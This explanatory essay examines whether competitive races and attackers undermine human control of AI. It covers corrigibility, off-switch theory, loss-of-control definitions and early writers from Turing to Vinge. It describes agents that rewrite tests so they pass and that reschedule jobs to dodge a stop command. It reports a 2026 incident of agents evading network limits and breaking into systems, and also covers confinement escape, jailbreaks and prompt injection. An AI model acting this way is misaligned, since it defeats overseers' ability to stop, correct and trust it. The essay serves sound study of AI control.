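# Whether competitive and adversarial pressure undermines the controllability of AI systems

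## What does it mean to control an AI system, and what puts that control under pressure?

The controllability of an AI system is the degree to which people can stop, correct and direct it, and know when they need to. Many researchers and policymakers argue that two kinds of pressure weaken this control: competition among the companies and states that build AI systems, and attacks by people who try to misuse, hijack or steal those systems. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that the companies building the most powerful systems admit to catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solutions, yet describe themselves as locked in a race. Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts. In July 2026, the news outlet Rudaw reported, the Panel warned that there is no scientific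 guarantee that AI will remain under human control.

Public debate often confuses arguments about how likely control is to fail in a race with warnings that no one can rule failure out. The two claims need different evidence.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units in layers. The model's weights are numbers that record the strength of the connections between units. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training by running the network on a huge number of examples and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a first stage of training that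 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In later stages, developers refine the model, often by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising others.

An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, so a developer who finds a fault has no faulty line of code to delete. The weights are data, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models after release.

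An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone reads about them, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice. Three parties share responsibility for an agent: the developer trains the model, the operator runs it in a product or organisation, and the user gives it tasks.

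### Three parts of control

Control of an AI agent depends on whether people can stop it, whether it tends to accept correction, and whether people can see and judge what it does. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose a payments company has a coding agent repair its billing software overnight. The agent can read the code, run tests, rent cloud servers and send changes to the live system.

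One night, a company's AI agent starts deleting customer records, and the engineer on duty sees this in the log. The agent obeys any instruction it receives, but it reads new messages only between jobs. The current job is running on forty rented servers, and the only manager with authority to cancel them is asleep. An off-switch is any technical or organisational way of halting a system, from a stop command to cutting its computing power, and this company has no working one.

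On another night the stop command gets through, and the agent responds by copying the unfinished job into a scheduler that will restart it an hour later. The engineer notices and shuts the servers down, so no harm results, but the agent lacks corrigibility, which is the disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting them or trying to cause them. An agent that provokes its own shutdown to escape a hard task also lacks corrigibility, because it too takes the decision away from people.

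Control also depends on human oversight, which means that people watch what a system does and have the authority and time to intervene. A good off switch and an obedient agent are of little use if nobody knows to intervene. Oversight fails if, for example, an agent doesn't fix a faulty billing calculation but rewrites the test that exposes it, so that every test passes. A reviewer with 300 changes to approve before noon approves this one with the rest, and customers receive wrong bills for a month.

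Safety engineers divide the problem in a similar way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) classifies failures by where the loop between a controller and a process breaks. The controller may get false or late feedback, as with the rewritten test. A correct command may never reach the process, as with the forty servers. The process may receive the command and respond unexpectedly, as with the scheduler. Or the controller may have accurate feedback and still take the wrong action, as when the manager learns that the agent has been rewriting tests but keeps it running because a customer expects the release on Friday. Better monitoring would not prevent this last failure. The paper also lists losses that a leading AI developer would find unacceptable, including loss of control over its own code and infrastructure, lost revenue, and a damaged reputation. A company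 in a hurry may have to accept one of these losses to avoid another.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also treats control as a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and as a matter of degree. Control depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. The payments company can lose control of one night's work but keep control of its business, and its customers may never have had any control. The paper also defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, AI could disrupt people's lives so much that they lose control even if no AI system gains any. Most of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for control of the AI system itself, and the argument about races and attacks is mainly about that kind of control.

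### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by disabling monitoring, concealing their actions or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions, that they can no longer steer the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both forms in its definition and adds that people could also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

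Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: the system is able to undermine control, it has a tendency to use that ability, and its setting gives it the opportunity. People decide the setting when they choose what a system may access and which actions it may take. Competition can directly affect those choices, because limiting access and permissions takes time and money.

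Writers disagree about how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* requires that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A runaway agent that engineers halt after a week could meet the Panel's definition but fall well short of Bengio and colleagues'.

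The difference matters for the best-known incident of 2026. The Panel reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and they broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In February, using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control as they define it. By September the Panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. Control failed in the agents' disposition and in the overseers' view of them, but people were still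 able to stop the activity and eventually did.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the Panel's emphasis on misalignment. They attribute the event to failures in corporate oversight and in the environment where the agents ran, and they want the response to centre on ordinary corporate liability. The Panel acknowledges that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Both accounts can be true, since a company can train a misaligned agent and also secure it poorly. They suggest different remedies, but competition could have caused either failure.

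### Competitive pressure as a slope

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in the essay *AI Governance* (2020) that a high-stakes race makes all parties more willing to cut corners on safety. In a later exchange with readers, Dafoe defined competitive pressure as the rate at which a developer's chance of winning rises as it invests more in winning, while its rival's investment stays the same. This is ∂p/∂x, where p(x, y) is the developer's chance of winning when it invests x and its rival invests y.

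Extra effort does not change a developer's chance of winning if luck alone decides the contest, and it barely changes that chance if the developer is far ahead or behind. It makes a large difference when rivals are level and effort translates into performance. In a hypothetical case, a developer can spend ten million dollars on either speed or an extra month of safety testing. With a two-year lead, spending the money on speed might raise its chance of winning from 95 to 95.1 per cent. Against an equal rival, the same spending might raise it from 50 to 60 per cent. The testing costs the same in both cases, but choosing it over speed means giving up a 0.1-point gain in the first and a ten-point gain in the second.

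One reader objected that competition often improves safety, since people pay more for safe cars and safe baby products. Another noted that when Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 per cent of its buyers took it. Dafoe accepted that competition rewards safety that helps a company win, and proposed to use the word "safety" for the safety that does not. This makes the claim more defensible but less informative, because it is close to a truism that rivals neglect what does not help them win. The substantive question is how much of control does not help a company win. Customers will pay for a coding agent that stops on command, but they have much less reason to pay for protection of a stranger's network.

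The same definition covers operators, users and states. If a payments company's rival ships software twice as fast without reviewing the code, the company has a reason to drop its own reviews. Dafoe described the general pattern on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that when one group gains an advantage, others eventually have to adopt the same methods or lose resources to it.

### Hostile people and resistant systems

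Adversarial pressure comes from hostile people or groups who try to turn a system against its operator, steal it, or seize its controls. In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material that a system reads while working for someone else. For example, a coding agent might download a public software library whose documentation contains a hidden instruction to send passwords to a stranger. Theft of the model's weights is more serious still, because the developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computers.

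An AI system may resist shutdown without any hostile person being involved, because of how developers trained it or the task and setting people gave it. This is a different problem from an attacker taking control, although the damage may look the same. A remedy for one problem can even worsen the other. A perfectly corrigible system accepts correction from whoever holds the controls, so it would also obey a thief who seized them. Corrigibility therefore needs good security around it. The two problems can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or in the belief that AI systems should be free of it. That counts as adversarial pressure because a person supplies the aim.

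### The premises of the argument

The claim that pressure undermines control rests on four premises:

1. Control costs time, money or performance.
2. Rivals penalise those who pay for it.
3. Adversaries look for the worst case, so good average behaviour is not enough.
4. A serious failure by one actor can harm everyone.

Much oversight costs money because somebody has to read the agent's changes before they go live, though some safeguards pay for themselves by making a product more dependable. Whether a company is penalized for bearing that cost depends on the market and the law. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, but a regulator or an insurer could reverse that penalty. Where nothing reverses it, the fear is that rivals will enter a race to the bottom, cutting safety measures step by step because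 each fears falling behind. Researchers who model such races examine whether low spending on safety is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice.

An attacker who keeps trying can get past a safeguard that rarely fails. If a system rejects hostile instructions 99.9 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries a thousand variations, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Developers try to find such weaknesses first through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system break its rules. An attacker can still succeed by finding a single important weakness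 that the testers missed.

The fourth premise explains why self-interest might not lead developers to correct the problem. A company has good reason to guard against losses it would bear itself, but a loss of control can also hurt others. The break-in at Hugging Face began with another firm's agents, and the Panel warns that AI failures can cross company and national borders. Because some of the benefit of careful control goes to outsiders, a developer that counts only its own losses will invest too little in it.

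### The strong and the weak reading

The strong reading is that nobody can guarantee control of AI systems while developers race and adversaries attack. A guarantee is an assurance that holds in every case covered by its stated assumptions. Supporting the strong reading would require proving that no design can meet the requirements, as some formal models of shutdown attempt to do, or showing that every proposed guarantee depends on an assumption that rivals or attackers can break. A design with a proof of safety would refute it if the proof's assumptions survived competition and attack. Ten years without an accident would not refute it, because a low observed failure rate doesn't show that control holds in every case.

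The current lack of a guarantee is weaker evidence for the strong reading than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable thresholds. They class this as a gap in scientific understanding and treat competition separately, as a market failure. According to Le Poidevin's Reuters account, the Panel's July report also attributes the missing guarantees to technology outpacing both science and policy. Competition may widen the gap by speeding up the technology, but a single careful developer with no rivals or enemies would still face it.

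On the weak reading, pressure makes control failures more likely. Evidence for this would include developers shortening tests because a rival has released a model, operators removing human reviewers to keep up, and systems failing more often under attack than in ordinary use. It would count against this reading if safeguards grew stronger as competition intensified, or if customers reliably moved to more careful suppliers. There is some evidence against it. In 2025, a year of intense rivalry, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards each risk calls for. However, most such measures remain voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about their long-term effect.

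A rising number of incidents would not show whether the weak reading is true. Agents are becoming more capable and more common as competition grows, and both trends would produce more failures even if no developer cut corners. Useful evidence would come from comparing similar systems under more and less pressure, or from tracing a particular decision to the reasons for it. For the OpenAI incident, that means finding out whether people neglected security because they were rushing.

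## Why did early writers doubt that machines could simply be switched off?

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the idea of switching off an intelligent machine in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, first broadcast on 15 May 1951 (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). In a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing supposed that people might keep a more intelligent machine subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He argued that people would feel humbled as a species even if this worked, but he did not say that it would fail.

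Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme of the same period. He argued that thinking machines would soon surpass people because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his conclusion that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control". Turing did not explain how the machines would do this while people could still cut the power.

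Later writers offered five explanations for why a machine might not be switched off, and only the first requires the machine to have goals. Its goals might give it a reason to prevent shutdown. It might act faster than people can judge. People might depend on it too much to turn it off. Its owners might keep it running because they fear a rival. Hostile people might get hold of it.

### Speed and missing information

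Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the first detailed case for doubting that machines could simply be switched off. His main evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was a program that learned to play checkers. It reviewed past games and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as pieces lost and freedom of movement. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such programs no longer have completely effective control over them. This overstates the case, since the programmer could still switch the machine off, but the rest of Wiener's argument depends only on the fact that the programmer could no longer foresee the program's play.

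An off-switch helps only if an operator can notice that something is happening, understand that it is harmful, and act before the harm becomes irreversible. A better switch shortens only the time needed to act. Wiener gave the example of a driver who hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

Another of Wiener's examples doesn't involve great speed. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The off-switch worked, so he could have halted the factory on any day of those six months, but human oversight failed because he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because no signals come back from their limbs.

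In a chapter of the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener questioned a claim he had often heard, that learning machines pose no new danger because we can turn them off when we like. He argued that people who build a machine will not necessarily know when it has reached the danger point. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he applied the same reasoning to failsafe devices, which engineers design to fail harmlessly, as when a pump breaks down by emptying itself instead of exploding. He thought these devices work against a danger that engineers already understand but are of very little value against one that nobody has recognised. Wiener still wanted manual controls, and wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-regulating car without a handle for taking over.

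Computers already worked faster than people in 1960, but it was conjecture that people would hand them irreversible decisions and that understanding would lag behind performance. An engineer can make a machine wait for approval, which lengthens *h*. However, waiting sacrifices some of the speed that makes the machine useful, and competitors might not accept the same delay.

### Samuel's refutation

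Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program that Wiener relied on. Four months after Wiener's article, Samuel published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from malfunctions nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified.

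The view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do was respectable and had a long history. Jones records that the physicist Douglas Hartree cited Ada Lovelace's remark to that effect in the opening talk of Turing's radio series. The statistician I. J. Good thought the idea was becoming less convincing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he observed that computers could now play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have found.

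Samuel was right about much of this, including that his program had no wish to win, though some of Wiener's language suggested otherwise. Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, because clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave has human reasons to resent a master, and Wiener gave no evidence that a machine would have any. Samuel's reply also keeps responsibility with people, because if a machine does harm, somebody specified its task badly or used it carelessly. Tucker and colleagues argued similarly in 2026 when they blamed corporate oversight for the conduct of OpenAI's agents.

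However, Wiener's main argument does not depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory is dangerous because it does exactly what its owner specified. Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in is true only in a limited sense, and it offers little reassurance. He supplied a learning procedure, which produced weightings he had not chosen, and the program beat him using them. Developers of neural networks specify even less of the final behaviour.

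Samuel kept to his view. The abstract of his *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) calls the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern as an almost paranoid obsession and his fears as largely unjustified. He conceded that computers had outgrown some of the physical limits that had reassured Wiener in the early 1950s. Two decades without a disaster are some evidence for Samuel's view, but the computers of that period mostly stored and processed information, so they hardly tested Wiener's warning about learning machines that make irreversible decisions.

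### Goals that imply survival

In 1962, Good briefly considered whether a machine might protect itself. He suggested that a selfish machine might not wish to design a better one to replace it, and that people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead. In his better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In a passage quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

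A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote Good often omit this condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building the machine early. The condition is nearly circular, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but could trust its answer only if it were already under control. Good gave no argument for whether the machine would be docile or resist.

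In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason why AI systems might resist being switched off. He considered systems that choose whichever action they expect to achieve most of their goal. A system achieves nothing more once it is off, so staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. Suppose a chess robot counts only games won, and expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on and none if its owner turns it off tonight. If it can block the shutdown with effort that would otherwise have won ten games, it expects to win 990 games by blocking and none by accepting, so it has a reason to resist even without a fear of death. Omohundro also used a chess robot as his example, and predicted that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

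The same reasoning applies to correction. If a chess robot's owner makes it care about draughts, it will win fewer games of chess, so the change is a loss by the robot's current goal. Omohundro's systems would therefore not be corrigible, even if nobody tried to turn them off. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, likewise thought the danger came from AI systems' indifference rather than malice, because they might use the scarce resources that people need to survive.

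This argument answers Samuel on his own terms, because self-preservation is a subsidiary intention in his sense. The programmer specified winning at chess, and staying on follows from that goal. But the argument rests on several conjectures. In 2008 nobody knew whether developers would build systems that pursue a goal so consistently. The system must also represent its own shutdown as a possibility and have some means of preventing it. Samuel's program met neither requirement, because it represented nothing beyond the board. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them, which leaves open the possibility of a design that does. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, later denied that any design could guarantee control.

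### Confinement

If a machine might resist shutdown, its owner can try to remove its means of resisting. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could hold superhuman machines within rules or physical confinement and examine their results before using them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. In one hour of the captors' time, the prisoner would have about 114 years to devise "helpful advice" that also led to release.

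In his thought experiment, Vinge assumes that the machine has a reason to get out, that extra thinking time makes it more persuasive, and that its captors act on what it tells them. There was no evidence for any of these assumptions in 1993. The machine has much less opportunity to influence captors who accept only chess moves from it than captors who accept business plans.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined more systematically how to control an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its owner can isolate it physically, limit its answers, reset it after each question so that it cannot build a plan across conversations, and try to shape its goals so that it has no interest in escaping. Each method leaves a gap. Isolation, for example, does not stop the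 oracle from persuading the people who read its answers to act for it. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

Confinement also conflicts with the reason for building the machine. Suppose a drug company has an oracle that may answer only yes or no. The company can ask whether a molecule is likely to bind to a protein, and the answer can do little harm. It would learn far more from a full design for a new drug and the steps for making it. But its chemists might be unable to check every step, and anything wrong with the design could then escape confinement unnoticed. Each restriction the company lifts makes the oracle more useful but weakens its confinement.

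### Dependence

In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger was people's intellectual laziness. People might leave decisions to machines because they worshipped gadgets or did not want to decide for themselves. If machines ever outsmarted people, he said, that would be suicide and not assassination. *God & Golem, Inc.* adds that people like to pass responsibility for a dangerous decision to a device that seems objective, a motive unrelated to efficiency. A manager who overrules the machine and is wrong takes the blame alone.

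The best-known form of this argument was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in the magazine *Wired* in 2000. He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who wrote it only when he turned the page. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but felt that he had to confront the reasoning.

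In the passage, people let machines make more decisions because the machines decide better. As society grows more complicated, the decisions that keep it running become too complex for people to make well. By then people cannot turn the machines off, even though a working switch may still exist, because doing so "would amount to suicide". The passage does not suppose that machines seize power or that people deliberately hand it over. This is the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

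An owner will switch a system off only when leaving it on would do more harm than turning it off, and growing dependence on the system increases the harm of turning it off. Societies already depended on electricity and telephones in this way in 2000, but it was conjecture that machines would come to make the important decisions and that people would let themselves lose the ability to make them. People can keep that ability if they choose to. For example, a hospital that relies on computers can keep paper forms and train its staff to use them. But the training costs money every year and has no benefit until the system fails, so a hospital under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop it.

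### Rivals and hostile people

Suppose two banks each have a program that forecasts prices, prints a list of recommended trades and stops. The program has no goals and no representation of itself, and all of Samuel's refutation is true of it. A clerk at each bank checks the list before anyone trades. Then one bank connects its program directly to the market, and its trades arrive seconds earlier than its rival's. The rival dismisses its clerk and connects its program too. When the programs later make an error, thousands of trades go through before anyone notices. Both banks can still switch their programs off, but neither wants to do so at the first sign of trouble, because its rival would take the market if it went offline for an hour.

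Early writers first saw this kind of pressure between states. Good wrote in 1962 that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since rival machines might otherwise come into conflict. He was still optimistic about rival American and Russian machines, which he thought would presumably meet at a summit and decide to join together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Good became much more pessimistic later in life, and James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that he came to suspect that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the opening line of his 1965 paper, because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Wiener could not rule out that the United States, the Soviet Union or both were considering learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Richard Danzig, a former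 US Navy secretary, has since written about the wider tendency of militaries to adopt technologies they cannot fully control.

Vinge argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of every advance in automation are so great that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted versions, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman later modelled this trade-off between safety and speed mathematically, as a race.

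Vinge's claim about bans is too strong. A ban may not pass the technology to someone else if others can't build it, or if they can be detected and punished. Wiener pointed out in his 1964 interview that people had restrained technical advance more than once, and that a country that makes a new weapon need not use it immediately. Vinge's claim about rules also rests on the guess that safety always reduces ability. It does for the clerk who delays each trade, but competition can also reward safety, as one of Dafoe's readers objected.

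Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed remedies in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of task. They sorted the proposals into measures for society, such as regulation; external constraints on the AI, such as confinement; and internal constraints built into its design. They begin their account of the risk with economics, arguing that owners have strong incentives to automate most tasks, so a flawed system may gain influence simply because people find it useful.

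In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala examined how an AI might get out of confinement and wrote at length about owners who let it out. They may do so for profit or because competitors have already released theirs. An owner can also do this gradually, by widening the powers of a system already in use. Others may release an AI because they are confident that it is safe, think it deserves freedom, or are desperate, as when a country is losing a war. Criminals and terrorists may release one to do harm.

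Sotala's scenarios are disjunctive, meaning that any one of them would be enough. A perfectly secure box would stop an AI from escaping, but it would not stop the owner from letting it out. Listing possible routes does not show that any of them is likely, and several may depend on the same uncertain assumption about how capable AI will become. Some routes also had more evidence behind them than others. In 2018 nobody had seen an AI talk its way out of confinement, but companies in many other industries had taken risks to keep up with competitors.

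Hostile people can defeat an off switch without persuading the owner of anything. A bank, for example, cannot turn off a stolen copy of its program. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report in 1964 that a computer in irresponsible hands may be a dangerous weapon, just like a knife. Fano was defending computers, since nobody would think of banning knives, and like Samuel, he blamed the person holding the weapon. But if the person holding the system is the danger, a switch they control does not protect anyone else.

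## Can an off-switch or corrigibility be guaranteed in theory?

Suppose that one person runs one AI system, with no pressure from competitors and no risk of theft. Omohundro left open whether a better design could remove the system's reason to resist shutdown, and researchers have since tried to settle the question mathematically. They describe an agent by its utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, and assume that it picks the action with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. In this work, words such as "believes" and "prefers" refer only to that calculation. Nobody programs such a function into today's neural networks, so the theorems apply to real systems only to the extent that the description fits them.

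### Five criteria

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered an agent with a shutdown button and set out five criteria for its utility function:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
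5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A machine that does nothing meets the first four criteria, so the difficulty is meeting them in an agent that is also useful. The third guards against an agent that benefits from being shut down and deliberately causes harm so that its programmers will press the button. Thorstad (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026) drops this criterion because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

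Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive its programmers. They rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would still gain from deception and would search for forms of it that the penalty's definition did not cover.

### Indifference to the button

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an agent indifferent to whether it is shut down. For example, a chess robot might earn one point per win and expect to win 1,000 games if it stays on. If its designer gives it 100 points for shutting down, it gains by blocking the off button. If the designer gives it 5,000, it gains by getting someone to press the button. At exactly 1,000 points, it gains nothing either way.

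The right payment changes as the agent's prospects change, so Soares and colleagues studied a version that adjusts itself. The agent takes an action *a*, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It scores its normal utility U_N if nobody presses. If somebody does, it scores a shutdown utility U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

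If the shutdown button is pressed, the correction adds the value the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected value is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up even a small amount of value to change the probability of a press. It also shuts down when told to, which meets the first criterion.

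It fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to the shutdown command takes a little extra work. The agent will not do that work, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown. The correction fully offsets any loss of U_S, so the agent has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down completely.

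The design can also break the second and third criteria. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects to earn 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent expects 10 in that case, and the correction gives it the same expectation if the button is pressed. It therefore builds the arm. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads.

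Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the effects of actions might fix the coin problem. They thought the machinery problem was harder to fix, because full compensation is central to the method. Their results rule out this design but do not prove that every design must fail.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise the human's utility but does not know exactly what the human wants. If the human presses the off-switch, that gives the robot evidence that its plan was bad.

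The robot is considering an action worth *u* to the human. The human knows *u*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the human, which is worth E[u] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A rational human allows the action if *u* is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)] on average. Since max(u, 0) is always at least as large as both *u* and 0, waiting is worth at least as much on average as acting immediately or switching off.

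Suppose the robot gives a 0.6 probability to *u* = +1 and a 0.4 probability to *u* = −1:

| Robot's choice | If u = +1 | If u = −1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Waiting is worth 0.4 more than acting because it avoids a loss of 1 that the robot considers 40% likely. The robot leaves its switch alone because the human's decision is useful to it, so it needs no special rule about the switch.

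This is a strict guarantee because it holds for every distribution the robot might have. But it assumes that the human never errs, that asking the human has no downside, and that the robot has the right goal and can learn about *u* only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

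### A fallible human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that whether a machine should defer to a human depends on how well the human chooses. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not obey when the toddler presses a large red button. They model a human who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where u is the action's value to the human and β measures the human's tendency to err. When β is 1, the human wrongly stops an action worth +1 about 27 per cent of the time, and wrongly allows one worth −1 equally often. For a given β, both mistakes become rarer as the potential benefit or harm grows.

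Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which such a robot stops deferring, as a step towards studying several agents at once. If the robot's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

To see why, suppose μ is positive, so that the robot would act if it could not ask. Asking changes the outcome only when the human refuses, in which case the robot gains −*u* compared with acting. For a given *u*, the average gain from asking is therefore −*u* times the probability of refusal. That probability is e^(−*u*/2β) divided by a quantity that is the same for *u* and −*u*. Multiplying the bell curve for *u* by e^(−*u*/2β) gives another bell curve whose mean is lower by σ²/(2β). Because the divisor is symmetric, the gains and losses from asking balance exactly when the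 new mean is zero, which happens when μ = σ²/(2β).

When σ and β are both 1, the threshold is 0.5. A robot with a mean estimate of 0.4 asks, and one with an estimate of 0.6 acts without asking, even though it estimates a 27 per cent chance that the action is harmful. A robot with an estimate of −0.6 switches itself off without asking, which violates the third criterion of Soares and colleagues.

Learning can also make a robot less deferential. If it studies its user until σ falls from 1 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.125. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human's rationality is limited. A designer can keep the robot uncertain on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

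A robot may serve a fallible human better by ignoring their instructions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which an agent that inferred people's preferences could do better than one that followed their instructions literally. This supports giving a robot autonomy if its beliefs are sound, but people want an off-switch largely for cases where its beliefs are unsound.

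### Errors in the goal

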